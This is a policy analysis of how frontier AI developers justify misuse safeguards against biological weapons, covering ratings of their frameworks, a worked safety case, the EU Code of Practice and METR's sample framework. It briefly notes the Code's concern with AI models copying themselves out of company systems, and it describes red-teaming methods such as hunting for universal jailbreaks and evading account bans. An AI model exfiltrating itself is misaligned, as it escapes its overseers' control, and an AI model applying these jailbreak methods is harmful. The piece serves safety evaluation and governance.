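The three respond to the objection that critics would attack any number a company published. They say such criticism is largely the reason to publish, because people can only correct an estimate they can see. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt. But NASA's engineers know far more about how a rocket fails than anyone knows about how many people want to start a pandemic, so the comparison is a better argument for stating a tolerance than for trusting the estimate.

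Four of the five documents went out of date during 2025, when the companies issued new versions. The review used OpenAI's framework from December 2023, Anthropic's from March 2025, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's from February 2025. The main finding also applies to the new versions, since SaferAI graded them and found none that combined a severity with a probability.

### Could the companies have done better?

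SaferAI's scores suggest that different parts of risk management are weak for different reasons. Combining the best answers from all twelve companies gives a governance score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. For risk analysis and evaluation, the combined score is only 28%, 11 points above the median, so companies have little to copy from each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this work may not exist yet.

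METR's survey of the frameworks, which did not grade them, gives some support to this view. It found no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk, so companies had no industry norm to follow in 2025.

Measuring the risk from an AI model may require new science, but deciding how much risk to accept mostly doesn't, so the need for new science only partly excuses the companies' low scores. SaferAI's criteria also give credit for asking regulators or the public what risk they would accept, which doesn't require new science either. Google DeepMind scored 10% on this for referring to research and industry forums, and the other eleven companies scored zero. All twelve scored zero for explaining why they might accept more risk than a nuclear plant or an airline.

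Collman and colleagues suspect that companies have a strong incentive not to make an honest estimate, because it would show that continued development is reckless and scare off investors. They have no direct evidence of this motive, and a real shortage of data would also explain the missing estimates.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative could be a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the findings of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to and violations of such policies. His account suggests that a numerical tolerance would put similar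 pressure on whoever estimates the risk.

### Policies and tests of actual models

SaferAI graded only the companies' frameworks, which left out most of the evidence in the safeguard reports. Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available and OpenAI's red-teaming results did not count towards the companies' scores. An earlier edition of the ratings, from 2024, had counted all public documents. Stelling and colleagues changed this because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may record something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot.

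Grading companies on what they write down is reasonable for judging promises, but a careful company with a vague policy can score below a careless one with a detailed policy. Firm wording such as "we will" also scores higher than "we may", even if the company doesn't act on it. The graders acknowledge all this, and note that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could therefore get full marks for defining a threshold that it had set far too high.

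The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers both policies and practice. The nonprofit assessed seven companies in the July edition and eight in the December edition, using more than 30 indicators in six domains. Six independent experts in July and eight in December read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

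One domain covers safety frameworks. Another covers the tests companies actually ran on their flagship models, which in December included GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Company | SaferAI, whole framework | Safety Index, framework (July) | Safety Index, framework (December) | Safety Index, risk assessment (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | B |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C+ |
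| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI did better on testing than on policy, so SaferAI's percentages probably understate how much work they did. But better testing did not make up for the missing risk tolerances. One of the July reviewers complained that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. Another said that companies developing human-level AI needed to show "that risks are actually below an acceptable threshold" and that none had a plan to do so. That comment was about controlling future systems, but it applies equally to the biological safeguard reports.

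The July panel also found that no company had set out thresholds for pausing development that outsiders could verify. In December the Future of Life Institute reported that companies still lacked "transparent threat modeling, measurable thresholds, and clearly defined mitigation triggers". It advised Anthropic to replace its loosely defined criteria with numerical thresholds tied to risk, and OpenAI to link its thresholds to concrete harms and show that its safeguards would work in practice. It credited xAI for having some numbers, but a reviewer objected that they didn't clearly influence release decisions.

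SaferAI and the Safety Index judged Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework differently because they looked for different things. SaferAI lowered the company's marks for risk tolerance because the new version defined its thresholds less precisely and allowed comparisons with competitors' models to justify a release. The Safety Index praised the same version for covering more kinds of risk and for its early-warning tests, and raised the company's framework score from 1.5 to 2.45 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Part of that rise may be due to changes in the panel, which had gained two members. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores also rose, by about half a point each, although neither company had replaced its framework in the meantime.

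### The graders' own positions

SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. I see no sign of favouritism on risk tolerance, where G42 got 7%, the same as Anthropic. More generally, several of SaferAI's graders had also written the scheme from which they took their criteria, so they were unlikely to conclude that companies can manage risk well without following it.

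The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and its index gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the institute's own call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both count towards the grade for information sharing, so they affect a company's overall grade but not its grade for safety frameworks. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of creating superintelligence with current knowledge, and probably no tolerance from a leading developer would satisfy them.

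The groups' assessments are also not fully independent. The July index incorporated SaferAI's analysis of the frameworks, and the December edition used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do the grading. Agreement between SaferAI and the index is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Even so, any reader can check whether a framework states an acceptable level of risk, so the central finding doesn't depend on anyone's scoring weights or sympathies. Graders, critics and METR's neutral survey all support it. The rankings are much less reliable. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead.

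### Who should write the standard

Even a framework that earned full marks would have been written by the company itself. Gallagher argues that this is the deeper problem, because companies set the standards, test themselves against them and decide whether they have passed. Outside auditors wouldn't solve it, since a company audited against an undemanding standard will pass.

Her examples are not about biology, but they show what happens when a rule is vague. In February 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, that rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators disagreed, and no independent body could settle the question before release.

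The same month, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, and later said that extra tests had also found Deep Think safe enough to release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card seven days after the Deep Think update, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

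The law can encourage companies to be vague. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Regulators can enforce a precise tolerance much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. SaferAI's ratings reward precision, but a company that rates poorly faces only some embarrassment, not a fine.

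Anthropic defends its looser commitments by arguing that it can't bind itself alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Frontier Model Forum has likewise warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. These are reasonable arguments against one company adopting a strict tolerance by itself, but weaker ones against publishing the level of risk it actually accepts. They also strengthen the case for a common standard.

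Gallagher would model such a standard on financial accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law shouldn't set detailed rules because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. This is a serious objection to writing a particular jailbreak test into a statute, but it has less force against a public limit on risk, because how much risk of a thousand deaths people will accept depends little on how the latest model works.

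## The UK AI Security Institute's template and its worked safety case

The four companies already had a format available for their safeguard arguments. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic's report, the UK AI Security Institute published a five-step method for evaluating safeguards against misuse, with a template of questions for developers to answer. In May, three of its researchers and three outside co-authors wrote a complete example argument for an imaginary model. The example has a place for each thing the companies left out: a risk tolerance, a description of the attacker and an estimate of the remaining risk.

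### The five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards have to satisfy.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers off the system altogether, and some keep the other defences working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-teaming results, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
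4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a system that was robust at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write a justification, and show it to outside reviewers. The Institute also sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The first step matters most for the dispute over the 2025 reports. The Institute suggests deriving requirements from a company's existing policies. In its example, a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry them out. The Institute also considers it valuable for developers to name the threat actors they have considered and any assumptions they have made.

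Taken literally, the example requirement allows no failures, so no real safeguard could meet it. A developer that adopted it would have to decide at the fifth step, after seeing the results, how much failure was acceptable. The Institute's recommendations therefore cover some of the three missing items better than others.

| Missing from the 2025 reports | What the Institute recommends | What a developer could still leave out |
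|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | State the requirements the safeguards must satisfy | How much failure or harm it would accept |
| Attacker assumptions | Name the threat actors and the assumptions made about them | The attackers' budget, time and skill at jailbreaking |
| Residual risk | Justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them | An estimate of the remaining harm |

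A developer could follow all five steps and still publish a report that, like OpenAI's system cards, gives good evidence but states no risk tolerance. According to the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the Institute meant the template to be "lightweight". It also wanted companies to adopt the template voluntarily, so it had reason not to ask for too much.

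*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and assess each version of a product separately, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms. It also sketches "safeguard levels" that would indicate which threat actors a set of safeguards can stop, so a claim that safeguards are sufficient would include which attackers they are sufficient against.

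### How red-teaming becomes a measure of effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could give real help to someone planning a large-scale attack. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold T, which could be measured in deaths per year or financial damage.

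The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks spent trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. None of the four companies put a figure on its attacker's budget in 2025.

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents all the steps toward an attack. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. They may rephrase requests, split them up, and start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled.

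This produces a curve of success against effort instead of a single success rate. A flat curve means hours of work yield almost nothing. If it stays flat for a month and then rises sharply, someone has probably found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's public challenge produced such data, because the company knew how long participants took to pass each question.

The developer measures the delay from bans separately, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to replace each account to their totals. A second red team measures this time by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use, such as buying stolen identities.

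The curve is a safe guide only if the red team is at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people for their skill at jailbreaking and paying them a bonus for success. They say red-teamers should not own shares in the company, since they would profit from a release, and should have a budget to buy jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. They also say the developer should replace contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. OpenAI hired biologists with doctorates to attack GPT-5, but a doctorate is weak evidence of skill at jailbreaking.

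### How effort becomes expected harm

The next stage is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, a calculation that compares the expected harm with and without the AI system. It needs seven inputs:

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| N, the number of attempts per year | Survey of threat experts |
| H, the average harm from a successful attempt | Survey of threat experts |
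| f(t), how attempts are distributed by the time *t* that attackers put in | Survey of threat experts |
| p_none(t), the chance of success after time *t* without the model | Survey of threat experts |
| p_pre(t), the same chance with an unguarded model | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q, the number of requests a novice makes per day to an unguarded model | Threat experts, using capability tests |
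| E(r), the extra time needed to get *r* answers past the safeguards | Red-teaming |

In each scenario, the annual risk is:

R = N × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who put in different amounts of time. The uplift is then the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model:

U = R(guarded) − R(none)

To calculate R(guarded), the developer needs p_post(t), the chance of success with the guarded model. Clymer and colleagues get it by assuming that safeguards only slow attackers down:

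p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time an attacker would need to make *r* requests to an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time the attacker needs to reach the same point when the model has safeguards.

Suppose an attacker would make two requests a day to an unguarded model, and jailbreaking adds a day and a half to each request. Each answer then takes two days instead of half a day. After 100 days the attacker has 50 answers, as many as they would get from an unguarded model in 25 days. But if the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in 40 days, and it then works on every request, they have unrestricted use for the remaining 60 days, or none if they give up after 30 days.

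The equation can give a negative uplift when a person who spends months on failed jailbreaks does worse than one who never used the model. This is possible because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests in the same order, however long it takes. A real attacker could give up and go back to textbooks, so a cautious developer would count such cases as zero uplift rather than as a benefit of releasing the model.

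They list six assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, which could badly understate the risk if more people try because the model is capable. Another is that attempts are independent, although a jailbreak posted online could help many attackers at once. That would not change the average number of successes per year if each attacker's chance stayed the same, but the worst years would have more of them.

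### How expected harm becomes a decision

The developer releases the model only if the estimated uplift is below T, and then keeps testing, for example through a permanent bug bounty. If the estimate later approaches T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues say the one-month response time is arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless, so attackers partway through their projects progress as fast as they would with an unguarded model. With the paper's example inputs, the risk takes about three months to pass T, so a one-month response is fast enough. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause mass harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

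A developer who made this calculation could say how much a leaked jailbreak would increase the risk. Anthropic's report did not show how much the risk might grow during the 30 days it allowed for corrective action.

The complete safety case arranges all this as a hierarchy of claims with evidence for each. The red-teaming claims have detailed support, but the only evidence for several others is "expert assessment", including the claim that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. The specialists who tested ChatGPT Agent thought it would particularly help people with some laboratory experience, so a real developer would probably need a separate calculation for that group. The case also depends on nobody outside the company being able to remove the safeguards, but the Institute's principles don't cover security against theft.

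Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that a developer who makes every assumption pessimistic may end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one possible path, for developers to adapt to their own threat models and thresholds.

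### A calculation with a tolerance

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how a tolerance would work. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to carry out a biological attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with an unguarded model, so the model adds 0.9 percentage points. If the safeguards remove 90% of the added chance, the extra number of successful attacks per year is:

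20 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.018

That is one extra attack every 56 years, compared with one every five or six years if the company released the model without safeguards. If an average attack killed 10,000 people, the extra attacks would cause 180 expected deaths a year. The same safeguards, with the same test results, would meet a tolerance of 0.05 extra attacks a year (one in 20 years) but not a tolerance of 0.01 (one in 100 years).

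The 90% figure depends on how long attackers keep trying. Suppose it applies to people who spend one month looking for a jailbreak, each further month gives them another 10% chance of finding one, and a successful search gives them the full benefit of the unguarded model.

| Time spent looking for a jailbreak | Share of attackers who find one | Extra attacks per year | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.01 |
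|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 5% | 0.009 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 month | 10% | 0.018 | Pass | Fail |
| 3 months | 27% | 0.049 | Pass | Fail |
| 6 months | 47% | 0.084 | Fail | Fail |
| 12 months | 72% | 0.129 | Fail | Fail |

If a company tests its safeguards for a month but doesn't say how persistent it expects attackers to be, readers can't tell which row of this table applies. Anthropic described attackers who had up to a year.

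Attackers also differ in how long they persist. If 15 of the 20 give up after a month and five keep going for a year, the total is 0.046, just within the looser tolerance. The five persistent attackers account for about 70% of that total. If one more person persists for a year, the total rises to 0.051 and the model fails.

In reality, the chance of finding a jailbreak wouldn't stay at 10% a month, because of bans, repairs and jailbreaks that other people publish. The developer could replace the constant rate with an estimate based on its own data on bans and repairs.

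### Where the inputs could come from

A developer can measure the strength of its safeguards by red-teaming, but the other inputs are harder to get, and the number of attempts may be the hardest. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI could increase either, and the split also lets an analyst vary persistence directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one such model, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, even though cybersecurity has many real attacks to learn from.

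One way around this is to ask people about the final outcome. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points equals at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecasts were for 2028 and respondents also considered how safeguards would change the risk. The survey shows that specialists will give numerical estimates of this risk, but it doesn't establish their accuracy.

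*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the chance of success. It reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These are roughly the two conditions in the uplift model, no AI and an AI model without safeguards.

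Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. It also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

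So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

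These figures greatly change the illustrative calculation, which assumed that an unguarded model multiplies the chance of success by ten. If the multiplier were 1.32, the model would raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.132%, and 20 attempts a year would produce 0.0064 extra attacks. The model would then meet even the stricter tolerance without safeguards. At the top of the interval, 2.35, the unguarded model would cause 0.027 extra attacks a year, which passes the looser tolerance but not the stricter one.

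That would be a reckless basis for releasing an unguarded model in 2026. The trial left out planning an attack, buying materials, setting up a laboratory and releasing a pathogen, and AI may help more with some of these than with pipetting. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Models have improved a lot since the trial. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

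Other tests point to much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can bring people with limited biology training up to or beyond expert level, though the tasks were done at a computer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Good advice evidently doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, so there is reason to measure what people can do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers, funders and regulators to make such measurements of human uplift standard practice.

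Before the laboratory trial's results came out, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the large benefit they predicted from AI didn't appear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts. This is a problem for the example safety case, which takes most of its inputs from surveys of threat experts.

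The forecasters also estimated that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they expected other obstacles to limit the effect, such as difficulty getting materials or a lack of intent to cause an epidemic. A developer could use an estimate like this to relate a trial's result to its risk tolerance, and revise the estimate as evidence came in.

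### False precision

A figure such as 0.018 attacks a year looks like a measurement even when every input is a guess. Some people who want numerical limits share Anthropic's concern about the lack of real-world data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common limits for all developers by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success. They gave illustrative figures for cyberattacks but declined to give any for biology, because they judged sophisticated biological attacks to be so rare that none of the three quantities is observable. Surveys can make experts' guesses more orderly, but "nothing can validate them against attacks that have never happened".

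They instead describe the evidence that would justify a limit. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage of an attack, with ranges. Stricter measures would apply if the combined uplift exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of simulations. Most of the uplift would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as acquiring materials, stabilising the agent and delivering it. They reason that better planning does little to help an attacker who almost always fails at a later stage. They add that attackers may have several ways through some of these stages, and that laboratory automation is weakening the practical obstacles.

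Breaking a risk into parts can also introduce errors. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suspected that experts would do better if someone simply described the model to them and asked for the annual risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current risk models assume no correlations. In the calculation above, the people who search for a jailbreak for a year are probably the ones most likely to succeed in the laboratory, so assuming no correlation would understate the risk.

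Defenders of quantification reply that a developer should publish ranges. Suppose that, in the illustrative calculation, attackers make between 5 and 50 attempts a year, the unguarded model adds between 0.032 (from the laboratory trial) and 0.9 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, and between 5% and 50% of attackers get past the safeguards. The result then ranges from 0.00008 to 0.225 extra attacks a year, so the highest estimate is about 2,800 times the lowest.

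Even that result is more informative than "low". If the inputs are independent and each is uniformly distributed over its range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding the looser tolerance of 0.05 is about 3%, and the chance for the stricter one of 0.01 is about 27%. The added chance of success has the widest range of the three inputs, so another laboratory trial might narrow the estimate more than another month of red-teaming.

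The ranges also show why readers need to know which statistic a company compares with its tolerance. The average result, 0.0099, is just under the stricter limit of 0.01, but the 90th percentile, about 0.025, is well over it. The average's margin is too small to be a good reason for releasing a model. Clymer and colleagues define T in terms of expected harm, which means the average, but a company that worries about being badly wrong might prefer the 90th percentile.

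Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts, several of whom work on such models themselves, so their enthusiasm isn't surprising. But the argument holds up here. An outside virologist can't do much with a claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but if a model states its assumptions, she can object that 20 attempts a year is too many or that a novice would never spend six months on jailbreaks, and anyone can then check whether her objection changes the decision.

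Anterola and colleagues estimated that putting the most capable models on general sale adds about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage, compared with a reference level of $1 billion. Existing damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the estimate stays above the reference level throughout that range. Their estimate for access restricted to vetted customers is much closer to the reference level, and they say it depends on the calibration. Both estimates also rest on what they acknowledge are their own guesses about attackers and safeguards.

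## Acceptable risk and named attackers in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Security Institute could only recommend its template, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July, offers them a voluntary way to meet that requirement. Its Safety and Security chapter has rules on acceptable risk, attackers and estimates of harm, which the 2025 safeguard reports covered in little detail. But it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

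Independent experts led the drafting for nine months. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these rules, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. According to the European Commission's (2025) public list of signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

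### How a company decides what is acceptable

A signatory must explain in its safety framework how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. For CBRN weapons, it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached. The tiers may also include risk estimates. The signatory must justify why using the tiers keeps both the individual risk and the model's overall risk acceptable.

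These tiers are much like the capability thresholds that companies already had. They determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not when the safeguards are good enough. The duty to justify the tiers goes further, because a company that relies on safeguards has to explain why it can accept the remaining risk, though it judges that risk by its own criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which uses this part of the Code as a standard, paraphrases it as requiring "measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which is stricter than what the Code requires.

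The company must also leave a safety margin, in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or attackers get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. If a company tolerates 0.05 extra attacks a year and uses a threefold margin, its estimate would have to be below about 0.017. A model with an estimate of 0.018, like the one in the earlier illustration, would meet the tolerance but fail once the company applied the margin.

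*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies often leave out such margins. Marta Ziosi was one of the experts who led the drafting of the chapter.

Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates needn't be numerical. The European Commission gives "moderate" as an example of an adequate risk score, and accepts a pairing such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Anthropic's description of six routes to misuse as unlikely would therefore have been acceptable in form.

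The report to the regulator must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. This comparison shows how heavily the company relies on its safeguards. But if the company describes risk only with labels, a fall from "high" to "moderate" could mean that the safeguards halve the risk or cut it a hundredfold.

### Attackers who steal and attackers who jailbreak

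The Code is most specific about theft. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These groups already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.

The goal must also cover insiders, defined in the Code to include senior managers, researchers, industrial spies who have joined the company, and AI models that copy themselves out of its systems. Anthropic's May 2025 exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders is hard to reconcile with this requirement, although the Code sets no required success rate for the protections it lists, such as background checks.

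For jailbreaking, the Code requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It doesn't specify an attacker comparable to the ten professionals with a million euros. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people in the company's misuse scenarios, so the company needs some estimate of those people's skill. But the company writes the scenarios itself and is not required to make their contents public.

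A comparable definition for misuse could be one person with a science degree, a year to work, $30,000, twenty accounts and every jailbreak available online. Such a definition would show how much testing is enough. A professional hacking team of ten working full time for three months would put in about 4,800 hours, whereas FAR.AI spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5. A novice working alone is a weaker opponent than that team, so 80 hours might still be adequate.

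### What the regulator sees

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The European Commission requires it to contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the estimates of risk, with the assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model
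- the safeguards and their limitations
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

Anthropic's 2025 report did not specify the conditions under which its justification would fail. A company must update its report if one of its stated conditions occurs, and usually every six months for its most capable models. It can redact the report only if national security law requires it to. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

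The public gets much less, because a company has to publish just a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The company may remove sensitive details, and it only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, as the 2025 system cards already did.

Confidential reporting weakens the companies' best argument for secrecy, because a regulator can read a threat model without helping attackers. But confidential reporting only works if the regulator has enough experts to challenge what it reads. The drafting experts urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

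Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). It can therefore test a developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient instead of relying on the developer's evidence.

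These powers enforce the AI Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Because companies write their own acceptance criteria, the Commission would probably find it easier to penalise a missing report than an overly generous tolerance. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That grace period covers Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, but not GPT-5, which was released five days after the cutoff.

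### METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to meet these requirements. METR drafted it for a hypothetical developer and updated it in November 2025. METR warns that it doesn't believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that the text doesn't represent its recommendations.

In the sample, a model reaches the CBRN tier if its guidance significantly increases non-experts' chances of making or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR uses the models that triggered precautions in 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well as these on biology tests, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise.

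Before releasing such a model, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants advanced help with chemistry or biology, monitor for misuse and filter dangerous answers. It must also verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" can't find a universal jailbreak. The 2025 reports lacked this kind of qualitative tolerance, which describes a result that would stop a release. On a strict reading, GPT-5 would have failed because OpenAI was still repairing a universal jailbreak when it published the system card.

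The test still has gaps. METR doesn't specify how skilled the red-teamers should be or whether they get inside information, and "non-experts" is as vague as the companies' own "novices". Several other parts are blank or unfinished:

- The sample lists what the safety margin should account for, but gives no size for it.
- The forecast of when models will reach the next tier reads "a …% probability" within "… months".
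- A note tells companies whose models have already reached the CBRN tier to add a second one, which METR doesn't write.
- METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe how to judge overall risk, and offers only the general idea of combining impact and likelihood.

The August version included an example from another proposed framework, which would accept up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. METR left the example out of the November version. A company could therefore complete most of the sample without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

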